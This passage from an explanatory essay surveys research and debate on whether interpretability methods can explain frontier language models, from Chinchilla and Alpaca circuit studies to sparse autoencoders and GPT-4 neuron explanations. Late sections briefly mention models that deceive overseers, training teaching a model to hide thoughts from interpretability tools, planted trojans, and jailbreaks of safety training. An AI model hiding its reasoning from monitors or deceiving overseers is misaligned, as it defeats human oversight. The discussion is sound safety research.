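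If these three dimensions represented a position in a list, they should work for any labels. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. The representation was therefore partly general and partly specific to the usual four letters.

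With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. In informal checks, these heads barely attended to the numbers. Describing them as finding "the nth item" is therefore accurate only for the kind of list in which they were discovered.

The researchers also wrote a short program to describe a correct letter head, with variables for the item numbers, the number of the correct item and the identity of each token. They conceded that the variable names were only approximately right. Someone reading the program would wrongly expect the model to treat "A, B, C, D" and "1, 2, 3, 4" alike. They thought such differences could matter a great deal for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. An explanation would be most useful for inputs like these.

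The methods for finding important components therefore worked on a model 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, but the attempt to explain what those components represent only partly succeeded. The model's size may not be the reason for this. Nanda guessed that such representations are messy at every scale and became slightly more optimistic about studying small models, where experiments are much faster. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small supports this guess, since it also generalised to some prompts and failed on others. But both cases involve simple tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether more complex abilities are equally messy in small and large models.

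### A price comparison in Alpaca

Two months before the Chinchilla study, Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford (2023) took a different approach in *Interpretability at Scale*, starting with possible explanations and searching a model for signs of them. They used Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They told it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

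They wrote down four procedures that would solve the task perfectly:

- Check whether the price is above the lower bound, store the result as true or false, and compare with the upper bound at the end.
- Check both bounds, store two true-or-false results, and say yes if both are true.
- Find the midpoint of the range and check how far the price is from it.
- Store the whole range as a single item and compare the price with it at the end.

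All four procedures give the same answers, so no test of outputs could tell them apart, but they store different intermediate values. Wu and colleagues looked for these values by swapping parts of Alpaca's activations between two prompts. For example, both prompts might give a range of 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, with a price of 9.50 in one and 3.50 in the other. The price of 9.50 is above the lower bound but fails the upper-bound check, so the answer is no. Replacing the result of that check with the result from the 3.50 prompt changes the second procedure's answer to yes. If Alpaca stores that result in some part of its activations, copying that part should also change its answer to yes.

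The right part is hard to find because it may be spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The researchers trained a matrix that rotates this space so that each stored value would line up with its own block of dimensions. The training rewarded rotations for which the model's answers after a swap matched those of the proposed procedure. In an earlier version, people had to choose the size of each block by trial and error. The new version, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, also learns the sizes, which made the search practical in a model as large as Alpaca.

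At best, the first procedure, with one stored result, matched Alpaca on 90% of swaps, and the second, with two, matched it on 86%. The procedures based on the midpoint and the whole range reached only 70% and 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. Alpaca therefore appears to store two true-or-false values, one for each bound. These values were clearest around the tenth layer, shortly after the price, and the model later copied them to the final token. Each took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

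These stored values in Alpaca also generalized to other prompts. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text at the start, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the match by only a few percentage points. The correct letter heads in Chinchilla partly failed similar tests.

As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a LLaMA model with random parameters, which could not do the task. At some tokens the search still reached a match of 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. All of these matches disappeared when the prompts changed. The researchers expected accidental matches to be more likely in very large models, because a larger space contains more directions that can be made to fit. An explanation of a frontier model would therefore need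 stricter tests than an explanation of GPT-2 small.

The search can also confirm only procedures that people have thought of. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, along with the possibility that a model stores values in a way that no rotation can separate. They identified what Alpaca stores but not how its heads and MLPs compare the two numbers. Alpaca is about 60 times larger than GPT-2 small, which narrowed the size gap with GPT-4, but the task was hardly more difficult than the greater-than task.

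### Larger vision models were no easier to read

Researchers had some reason to hope that larger models would be easier to understand, because a model with more neurons could give more features their own neuron and rely less on superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

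Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of the model, such as a neuron, and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and two of the newest designs were slightly harder.

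Even the 80% overstated how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. In two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell almost to chance when participants had only computer-generated images to guide them.

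The study is weak evidence about GPT-4. Its largest model was smaller than GPT-2 small, and it tested single units, which are often polysemantic, instead of features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also found a flaw in the test. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, probably because they ruled out the image that resembled the least activating ones. Correcting for this reverses the original study's ranking of those two models.

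Colin and colleagues therefore designed new tests and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants either clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new image or described the feature in words. Across six models, performance on standard tasks did not predict how readable a model's features were. Four widely used general-purpose models had less readable features than an older type of model of the same size. Models had more readable features when those features responded to small, well-defined parts of an image and when the model grouped objects into broad categories much as people do. More capable models did not necessarily have either property, although DINOv3, whose training encouraged localised features, scored higher on the clicking test than its predecessor, DINOv2.

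## The view that the gap was an engineering problem

Larger vision models were no easier to interpret, but some researchers still expected better tools to close the gap with GPT-4. The best-known case came in October 2023, when Anthropic announced the dictionary learning results in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*. Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

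Anthropic's researchers had changed their minds quickly. In May 2023 they had written that solving superposition would not be "extremely low-hanging fruit". They could already break some activations down into sums of a few simple-looking directions, but they were not convinced that these were the model's real features rather than a convenient way of looking at it.

### Why a list of features would change the problem

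The argument starts from how fast the number of possible internal states grows. Suppose each of the 512 neurons in the one-layer transformer could only be on or off. The layer would then have

$$2^{512} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{154}$$

possible states, and each extra neuron would double the number. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to understand such a space unless it splits into parts that make sense on their own. If it does, 4,096 features need only 4,096 explanations, and the work grows in step with the number of features. Polysemantic neurons do not provide such a split, so before 2023 more computing power would not have helped much. Researchers did not know what to compute.

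If sparse autoencoders supply the missing parts, the remaining work is familiar in kind but very large. Bricken and colleagues expected it to be expensive, giving the example of a 20-billion-parameter autoencoder for a single layer. Their "silver lining" was that much of the field's agenda would now depend on a hard scaling problem, and frontier labs are good at those. They had also seen the method improve with scale, since training the autoencoder on more data made its features look sharper. Networks are also far easier to experiment on than brains, because researchers can record every neuron, switch any of them off and try any input.

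Chris Olah, who led this line of research, asked on Twitter that month whether the approach would work on large models, and whether a microscopic understanding of a large model could become a macroscopic story that answers the questions people care about. Only the first is clearly an engineering question, so Anthropic's claim was narrower than it sounds and applied only to the next obstacle.

### Features that recur and features that form families

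The case is stronger if features recur across models, because work on a small model then gives researchers a start on a large one. Bricken and colleagues matched features between their own two transformers, and also found features that resembled neurons from earlier work. Features for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals looked like neurons Anthropic had seen in its SoLU models. Features for Australia and Canada vaguely resembled neurons for world regions in CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions. They found no clear counterpart to CLIP's neurons for emotions.

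The idea came from vision models. In a 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that models trained on buildings and scenes form many of the same features as models trained on pictures that include cats and dogs, but that the similarity was greatest in the early layers. In later layers, the buildings model had neurons for the angle of view, while the other models had features for dogs and cats. CLIP also had familiar early layers, but near its output Olah's team found neurons unlike any they had seen before, such as one that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "banana". GPT-4's advantages over GPT-2 probably depend on abstract features like these, and the evidence that they recur across models was much weaker than for early-layer features.

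Even with features that recur, a frontier model might have far too many for anyone to read. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hoped that the features would be organised, like a large database that people can understand because its entries follow a pattern. The SoLU models, for example, seemed to contain neurons for a particular token in a particular language. A model with such a feature for each of 10,000 words in 50 languages would have 500,000 of them, but a list of the words and a list of the languages would be enough to describe them all.

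Olah also cited vision models with separate branches, in which related neurons ended up in the same branch during training. Networks without branches showed a similar grouping in their connections. Most of his examples came from vision models, and he expected language models to have similar structure hidden by superposition. That was a reasonable guess, but nobody could test it without first removing the superposition.

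### Coarse dictionaries and scaling laws

Feature splitting offered another way to cope with the number of features. If a small dictionary summarises what a large one would find, researchers can start with a coarse view and refine it only where they need to. Bricken and colleagues had worked this way with their base64 features. They thought the same approach might suit large models, and that choosing exactly the right number of features would then matter less. Leask and colleagues later found that small dictionaries miss some features altogether. This weakens the case for the approach, because researchers would have to decide where to look more closely without knowing what the small dictionary had left out.

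The biggest unknown was how much computation the larger dictionaries would need. Bricken and colleagues hoped to find scaling laws, formulas that predict how results change with the size of the model, the dictionary and the training data. They did not know whether the best number of features per neuron stays the same as models grow. If it stays the same, the autoencoder remains a fixed multiple of the layer's size. If it has to grow in proportion to the layer's width, a layer ten times as wide is about 100 times as large but needs an autoencoder 1,000 times as large, and the method becomes less practical with each generation of models. The need for training data might grow too. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the answers would determine whether the approach could reach frontier models.

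### Doubts among the optimists

Anthropic's researchers published a list of open problems along with their results. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" because they had no systematic way to tell whether the features they extracted were good ones. In May they had proposed a test based on information. For a table of activations $A$, the test counts the bits needed to write down both the feature activations $S$ and the dictionary $D$:

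$$A \approx SD, \qquad \text{total information} = H(S) + H(D)$$

A larger dictionary takes more bits, but it can make $S$ sparser, which saves bits. On artificial data, a plot of reconstruction error against total information changed direction when the dictionary size reached the true number of features. A similar change in a real model would have been good evidence that the model has a definite set of features. By October, Bricken and colleagues had seen no convincing sign of such a change.

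They also expected that even if autoencoders solved superposition completely, getting from thousands or millions of small findings to an account of the whole model would be another "fundamental barrier". The best example of a link between the two levels was induction heads, which produce a visible bump in the model's loss curve when they form during training. Olah speculated that many other circuits do something similar on a smaller scale, and that the smooth improvement of larger models is the sum of their effects. He called the ideas in his essay extremely speculative.

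Attention layers might also have superposition. Suppose a model has to learn that "keep … in" continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". In a one-layer model, what a head copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". A head that handles both phrases therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Anthropic trained toy transformers on patterns of this kind, with more conflicting patterns than heads. The models spread each pattern over at least two heads, whose combined output was right even though no single head implemented the pattern. If real models do this, circuits described in terms of whole heads, including those in GPT-2 small, may be misleading.

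The engineering argument is therefore convincing for only one step, extracting features from MLP layers and the residual stream. Deciding which features are good and combining them into an explanation of the model's behaviour were still scientific problems, and nobody knew whether more computing power would help with either.

### A short description inside the weights

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was optimistic for a different reason. On 23 September 2023 he publicly debated Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had written *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) the month before. Bushnaq called most published interpretability very bad and of basically no practical use. He thought only one explanation was probably right, which was Nanda's account of a small transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

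Bushnaq thought that researchers were using the wrong units. He compared them to someone who records the transistors in a laptop and asks which one is the Safari transistor. The transistors make sense only after someone maps their states to program code, which then separates into a browser, an operating system and so on. He expected neural networks to have a comparable mapping, and thought finding it would be no harder than many problems scientists had already solved.

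Bushnaq's reason was that networks work well on data they were not trained on. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has parameters, could fit its training data but would fail on almost anything new, because it would be little more than a lookup table. Because GPT-3 does not fail in this way, he concluded that the function it computes must be simple, with a description much shorter than its list of weights.

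He supported this with a result from statistics. The Bayesian information criterion is a standard formula for comparing models:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of data points and $\hat{L}$ the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better, so adding a parameter helps only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. Neural networks do better on new data than this penalty would suggest. One explanation is that the formula assumes each setting of the parameters gives a different function. In the model $y = abx$, however, every pair with $ab = 6$ gives the same line, so the two parameters count as one. According to Bushnaq, training finds solutions with an enormous amount of this redundancy.

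The argument has to depend mostly on the redundancy. Bushnaq began with networks that have more parameters than training examples, but large language models have more training tokens than parameters. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-4 had about seven, according to the leaked figures. A model with fewer parameters than data points can generalise while using all its parameters, as a straight line fitted to a hundred points does. Good performance on new text therefore does not by itself show that a frontier model has a description much shorter than its weights.

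Charbel-Raphaël objected that much of what a network learns may be memorised. Strong chess players memorise how to play many endgames, and a chess program may do the same, in which case there is no short rule to find. Bushnaq agreed that networks store some data this way, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother. He thought this part would be easy to understand because it is just a database, and that researchers could set it aside and study the algorithm that controls when to look something up.

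That reply works only if storage and algorithm can be separated. In one of Anthropic's large dictionaries for the one-layer transformer, a chain of features seemed to reproduce a stock phrase from software licences word by word. Those features shared the same 512 neurons with thousands of others, so researchers would have to undo the superposition before they could set the memorised phrase aside. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which generalises only partly, is not clearly either storage or algorithm.

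A short description might also be unreadable. A description of GPT-4 a hundred times shorter than its reported 1.8 trillion parameters would still contain 18 billion numbers. Bushnaq acknowledged that it took an additional leap of faith to expect the description to look like an algorithm that runs step by step. Charbel-Raphaël nevertheless called Bushnaq's argument probably one of the best he had heard that interpretability was feasible. Unlike Anthropic, Bushnaq thought the main scientific discovery had not been made yet.

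### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Much of the dispute was about whether interpretability was worth pursuing before anyone could say what it would achieve. Charbel-Raphaël had reviewed a list of proposed benefits and rejected nearly all of them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in a comment that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was reason enough to pursue it, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

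Charbel-Raphaël answered that one could defend any research programme with the same argument. He saw no alternative to examining each programme's difficulties and weighing its benefits against its harms. Another commenter suggested that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning should work on one directly and use interpretability to find where the theory fails. Ngo doubted that such theories would connect networks to the real world, and pointed out that interpretability had already uncovered general phenomena such as superposition and induction heads.

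There is some evidence for unplanned uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. It also cites a 2013 method for tracing an image classifier's decisions, which the inventors used to find a better classifier. Both examples made AI more capable, which Charbel-Raphaël had counted among the possible harms. Ngo's examples also come from sciences that succeeded. His argument is a good reason to fund some interpretability research, but it includes no estimate of whether the gap with frontier models would close.

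In a later review of his essay, Charbel-Raphaël moved some way towards the optimists. Some of his friends had tried sparse autoencoders without success, and he was surprised by how well the method worked at a larger scale. He guessed that computing power mattered a great deal in interpretability too, much as Anthropic had argued, though he still saw large problems with the approach.

### What the optimists predicted

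Ngo's argument sets no deadline, so no particular failure could refute it. Bushnaq did describe success, which would mean understanding a model's algorithms well enough to write a competent language model in ordinary code, without training a network. He kept his ideas about how to achieve this vague because he feared others could use them to build more powerful AI.

Anthropic's view is easier to check. If it was right, autoencoders trained on frontier models should find readable features, and their reconstructions should improve predictably with more computing power. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* later reported "smooth and predictable scaling" for autoencoders with up to 16 million features. Many features from small models should also reappear in large ones, and families of features should become visible once researchers undo the superposition. The share of a model's behaviour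 that the features don't reproduce should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow. If that share levelled off well above zero, or if millions of readable features still did not explain what a model does, the main obstacle would have been scientific.

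## The view that the gap would not close

Some researchers expected the gap to stay open even if the engineering went well. Critics often combined their reasons, but each requires different evidence. Charbel-Raphaël thought explanations were already too complicated even for a trivial task, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought they were too inaccurate. Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, criticised the field's choice of problems and its weak tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought there was too little time.

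### The size of one explanation

Charbel-Raphaël's main example was the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. In his debate with Bushnaq, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023), he called the study of this circuit excellent but said its description of such a simple algorithm was "already huge and incomplete". The description doesn't account for all of the model's performance or explain how the model predicts that a name should come next. In his essay, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that understanding the full circuit and the method behind it would require a three-hour video.

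He also cited Redwood Research's work on induction heads in a two-layer model. The researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right. After four refinements, their explanation preserved 86% of the loss. They did not expect to reach an explanation that was fully specific or fully understandable to humans.

Charbel-Raphaël doubted that anyone could say what a finished explanation of GPT-4 would look like. He thought that writing an ordinary program with the same abilities would take more than human intelligence, and that the program would be dangerous because people could easily improve it. A plain-language account might describe each token, each sentence or each paragraph, and he saw no obvious way to choose. He also thought a map showing that the model can write code and hack would add little to what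 ordinary tests show.

A complete list of features from sparse autoencoders would not satisfy him either. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that merely recognises guns. He worried about properties such as a model's awareness of its own situation, which combine harmless parts like the date, the location and the user's needs. Removing those parts would make the model less useful. His objection challenges the hope of Elhage and colleagues that a complete list of features could help show a model to be safe.

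He concluded that writing a system from scratch would be easier than reverse-engineering one, much as a programmer may prefer to rewrite a faulty module that nobody understands. Bushnaq disagreed. He said that programmers in 2005 could build databases but not a program that talks, so GPT-3 must contain algorithms that people don't yet know. He blamed the unwieldy descriptions on researchers' choice of attention heads and neurons as units of analysis.

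The complexity argument rests on thin evidence because it extrapolates from a few studies done by hand. The circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, and Lieberum and colleagues found only 45 important components in the far larger Chinchilla. The tasks differ, but the number of important components doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Describing what Chinchilla's components represent was harder, and that difficulty gives Charbel-Raphaël some support.

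### Worse than a much smaller model

Greenblatt did not mind if explanations were long. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's essay, he estimated that a full explanation could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need an explanation of at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. By the same calculation, GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters would need at least 360,000 pages.

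He was concerned with how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves. The test is to replace part of the model with what the explanation predicts, measure how well the model still works, and estimate how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. By his standard, a very good explanation would leave the model as good as one trained with 90% of the original's computing power. It should also be possible to explain almost any randomly selected part this well.

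Greenblatt wrote that published explanations typically left performance worse than that of "much, much tinier models", even though researchers had picked which parts to explain. His example was an unusually well-studied set of curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier. The explanation recovered about half of the loss, but he guessed that this was well under 10% of what training had put into the neurons.

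The two percentages differ so much because the first improvements in training are cheap and the last ones are very expensive. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a model is trained with a fraction $c$ of GPT-4's computing power, and its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by $0.15\,c^{-0.15}$. Suppose also that a crude model, which knows only how common each word is, exceeds it by 5. Then

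$$\text{share of loss recovered} = \frac{5 - 0.15\,c^{-0.15}}{5 - 0.15}$$

| Share of loss recovered | Equivalent share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1/170,000,000 |
| 90% | 1/15,000 |
| 98% | 1/28 |
| 99% | 1/6 |
| 99.95% | 9/10 |

On the invented curve, a model with GPT-2 small's training compute would recover 76–86% of the loss, so an explanation of GPT-4 could score 80% without covering anything GPT-4 can do that GPT-2 small cannot. The exact numbers depend on the curve, but any curve with sharply diminishing returns gives a similar pattern.

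The essay *Dmitry's Koan* goes further, arguing that statistics on sequences of up to three or four words account for almost all of a large Llama model's improvement over a model with random weights. A personal computer can store these statistics without any learning, and nobody would call them an explanation of Llama.

### The debate over 99%

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (December 2023), Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated the standard that explanations should meet. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation preserving less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might cover only abilities that posed no danger. He therefore thought explanations of large models needed to preserve about 99% of performance.

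Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the Negative Name Mover Heads. Three researchers he had supervised found that it generally suppresses words the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour preserved 77% of its effect on ordinary text, but a more specific version of the explanation preserved only 30–40%. Greenblatt's side estimated that a simple program for induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what an induction head contributes.

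Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling, and said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that 99% was necessary. He expected models to consist largely of many simple rules that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach. But he gave several reasons to doubt that it was necessary.

One argument against this view was that GPT-4's advantage may be concentrated in a few places. Nanda cited research on much smaller models, which found that larger models mostly improve by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, rather than doing slightly better on all of them. If so, researchers could explain the important cases without explaining 99% of everything. The sceptics replied that an overall percentage can't show whether an explanation covers those cases.

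Nanda also suspected that part of the shortfall came from the test. Replacing one component can disturb others that rely on its usual output, even if the explanation is correct. The sceptics thought the explanations might be wrong. Retraining the rest of the model around the replacement might help distinguish between the two possibilities, though it would create other difficulties.

They also discussed a more direct test, in which researchers would choose a task that only the larger of two models can do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and look for a small circuit that preserves 80% of the larger model's lead. Greenblatt's side expected this to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either, partly because factual knowledge is probably spread over many MLP layers. Even if the search succeeded, researchers would still have to explain the important parts it located. Greenblatt also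 said he would be very impressed if researchers could explain arbitrary parts of GPT-2 medium, a model far smaller than GPT-4, well enough for it to match GPT-2 small.

In the comments, John Wentworth suggested that instead of seeking a full explanation, researchers could look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of the computation, which would let them rule out everything else. Rohin Shah replied that circuits research already attempts this, and that the hard part is reaching 99% with a small circuit.

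### Whether better features would help

Nanda's remaining hope was that superposition caused much of the mess and that sparse autoencoders would clear it up. His opponents called this coherent but said it needed justification independent of the existing results.

Bushnaq doubted it too, although he was optimistic about interpretability in general. He imagined a model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into 50 numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws from those numbers. An autoencoder trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", even though that half has no concept of a giraffe. If someone set the numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one even though its training data contained none. The features would describe the animals in the data rather than the variables the model uses.

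Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought language models were different because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An autoencoder has limited space for each task, so it might find the 50 useful numbers instead of listing a thousand animals. Sam Marks reported that autoencoders found much better features in Pythia-70M than in a copy with random weights. This suggests autoencoders pick up more than patterns in the text, although later results from Heap and colleagues were less clear. Marks's result doesn't answer Bushnaq's question, because a trained model could still compute with variables other than those an autoencoder finds.

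Greenblatt's measure is the pessimists' strongest argument because it applies to any explanation and does not depend on how readable the explanation seems. But it sets a very high standard for uses that need only a partial explanation. One of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* said that interpretability was unlikely to provide strong evidence that a model is not deceptive, but that finding evidence of deception could be much easier.

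### Toy tasks and selected examples

Casper objected to the field's methods. In February 2023 he published the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, 12 posts in which he judged interpretability by whether it helps engineers find and fix problems in real systems. He wrote that mechanistic work had failed to produce competitive tools for this, and he discussed the posts in an interview with Filan (2023) that May.

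He thought the field's choice of tasks hid the main difficulty. When a simple procedure can solve a task, such as choosing between two names, researchers have a good idea of what to look for. But people train neural networks to solve problems that simple programs can't. If an advanced model fails in a dangerous way, the cause is unlikely to be a procedure that researchers already have in mind. Coming up with the right hypothesis would then be the hardest step, and small tasks let researchers avoid it.

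Casper also objected to cherry-picking. Some well-known papers illustrated what neurons respond to with images much clearer than typical ones from the same kind of network. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some will look meaningful by chance, and papers did not correct for this. Researchers had even gotten networks to do a task just by deleting the unhelpful parameters. So even if part of a network can do a task in isolation, the full network may do it differently.

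He proposed judging explanations by whether they help people do at least one of three things:

- predict how a model will handle new inputs
- change its behaviour through targeted edits
- replace it with a simpler program that does the same job

Casper and his colleagues had also built a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans, hidden triggers planted in a network to make it misbehave. Charbel-Raphaël agreed that interpretability should compete with other methods on equal terms. In 2023, researchers found ways to bypass the safety training of leading language models without explaining the models' internals. Charbel-Raphaël suspected that the AI safety community would have been very excited by the same result if it had come from studying circuits.

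Casper found most of the published explanations fairly convincing and praised the ablation tests of Wang and colleagues. His criticism shows that success on chosen examples was poor evidence that the gap was closing, but not that the gap can't close.

Many interpretability researchers accepted at least part of this. A Google DeepMind researcher, replying to Charbel-Raphaël, had become less excited about analysing circuits by hand and more excited about practical tasks that researchers will fail at if they misunderstand the model. The researcher noted that others feared this would draw effort away from basic problems such as superposition. Nanda wanted the junior researchers he supervised to study why models refuse requests, why they make things up and why some prompts get around their safety training. Greenblatt's side said they would be shocked and very impressed by success on these questions.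 They also wanted comparisons with simpler methods, such as training a small classifier on the model's activations.

Casper thought automating the search for hypotheses was the only mechanistic work the AI safety community should prioritise. One commenter called this slightly too demanding, arguing that human effort could remain part of the process as long as it grew much more slowly than the networks.

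### Too little time

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to understand the "giant inscrutable matrices" inside the models. On this view, the gap might still be open when the first very dangerous systems arrive, even if it could be closed in principle.

Charbel-Raphaël illustrated the distance with Evan Hubinger's scale, which divides interpretability into eight levels. Only the top two would help against a model that deceives its overseers. Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level two and noted that researchers had already found negative results at level four.

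He also cited two of Yudkowsky's earlier objections, which more time alone would not answer. Training a model to avoid thoughts that an interpretability tool detects also trains it to hide them from the tool. An advanced AI might also use concepts that no explanation could make understandable to humans. Charbel-Raphaël did not fully agree with all of Yudkowsky's objections, but he thought they had received too little discussion.

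Bushnaq saw no reason to expect good interpretability to take particularly long. In the comments on Charbel-Raphaël's essay, one defender of the field pointed out that people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. A critic answered that such a broad comparison gives almost no information about this problem. Another critic complained that the field's supporters had been making similar arguments for more than seven years, with too few results for the effort.

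Neither side measured how fast interpretability and frontier models were each progressing, and whether the gap was closing depends on what one measures. The Chinchilla study was published only eight months after the GPT-2 small circuit, so the models being studied grew in size faster than frontier models did. But this was progress in finding the important parts of large models, and much less in explaining what those parts do.

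The argument also depends on how fast AI companies move. Charbel-Raphaël wanted to slow AI development and wait a couple of decades before reconsidering whether people were ready to make advanced AI safe. The delay would give interpretability more time, though he thought researchers could reduce risks more by working on coordination and regulation.

### Charbel-Raphaël's second thoughts

Sparse autoencoders were the main reason why Charbel-Raphaël found the interpretability agenda more feasible in his later review, but methods for steering models through their internal representations also impressed him. He went through his old claims and rated how likely each was to have been right:

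| Claim in the 2023 essay | His later estimate that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor way to predict future systems | Over 90% |
| Reverse engineering has no clear route to success | Over 90% |
| Other methods usually do the same job better | 30–70% |
| Detecting deception through interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing all of a model's features to check its safety is bound to fail | 30–70% |
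| Interpretability could be harmful by making AI more capable | 10–30% |

He had therefore become unsure about features but not about circuits. He wrote that the circuit for choosing between two names was still roughly the most interesting one found in a language model, and that newer techniques were still limited to toy problems. He also could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He thought autoencoders still lost too much information, and he did not see how a list of features could rule out dangerous behaviour that emerges from their combination.

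Nanda also changed his mind, but in the opposite direction. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to expecting a "high chance of medium big deal".

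## The view that AI models would have to do the analysis

Most of the work described so far depended on people reading examples and planning experiments, and a frontier model has too many parts for that. Elhage and colleagues took one or two minutes to judge whether a neuron had an obvious theme. At two minutes each, one person would need about five working years to check the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 would have about 80 million neurons if the leaked figures are right and its MLPs are four times as wide as its residual stream. At the same rate, one person would need about 1,400 working years to check those neurons, and about 140,000 to check a dictionary with 100 features per neuron.

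Some researchers concluded that AI models would have to do the explaining. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, argued for this in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said a method has to work on single neurons, so that it misses no details, and on the whole model, because all the parts are connected. Most techniques worked at only one of these levels. Once researchers knew how to study one part in detail, Leike argued, AI models could repeat the procedure on all the others. OpenAI also expected explanations to improve as AI models did, which would help interpretability keep up.

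### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI tried this in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure for a single neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
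2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number next to each token, and ask for a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
3. Give a simulator, which was also GPT-4, only this explanation and some new excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score.

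A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Most neurons are rarely active, so random excerpts alone would be a poor test. The published scores used five of each neuron's most strongly activating excerpts and five random ones.

The correlation tests only whether an explanation predicts when the neuron is active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter test from the same paper, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs:

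$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of predictions differ. An explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the constant $\mu$. Because this test took a lot of compute, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable proxy.

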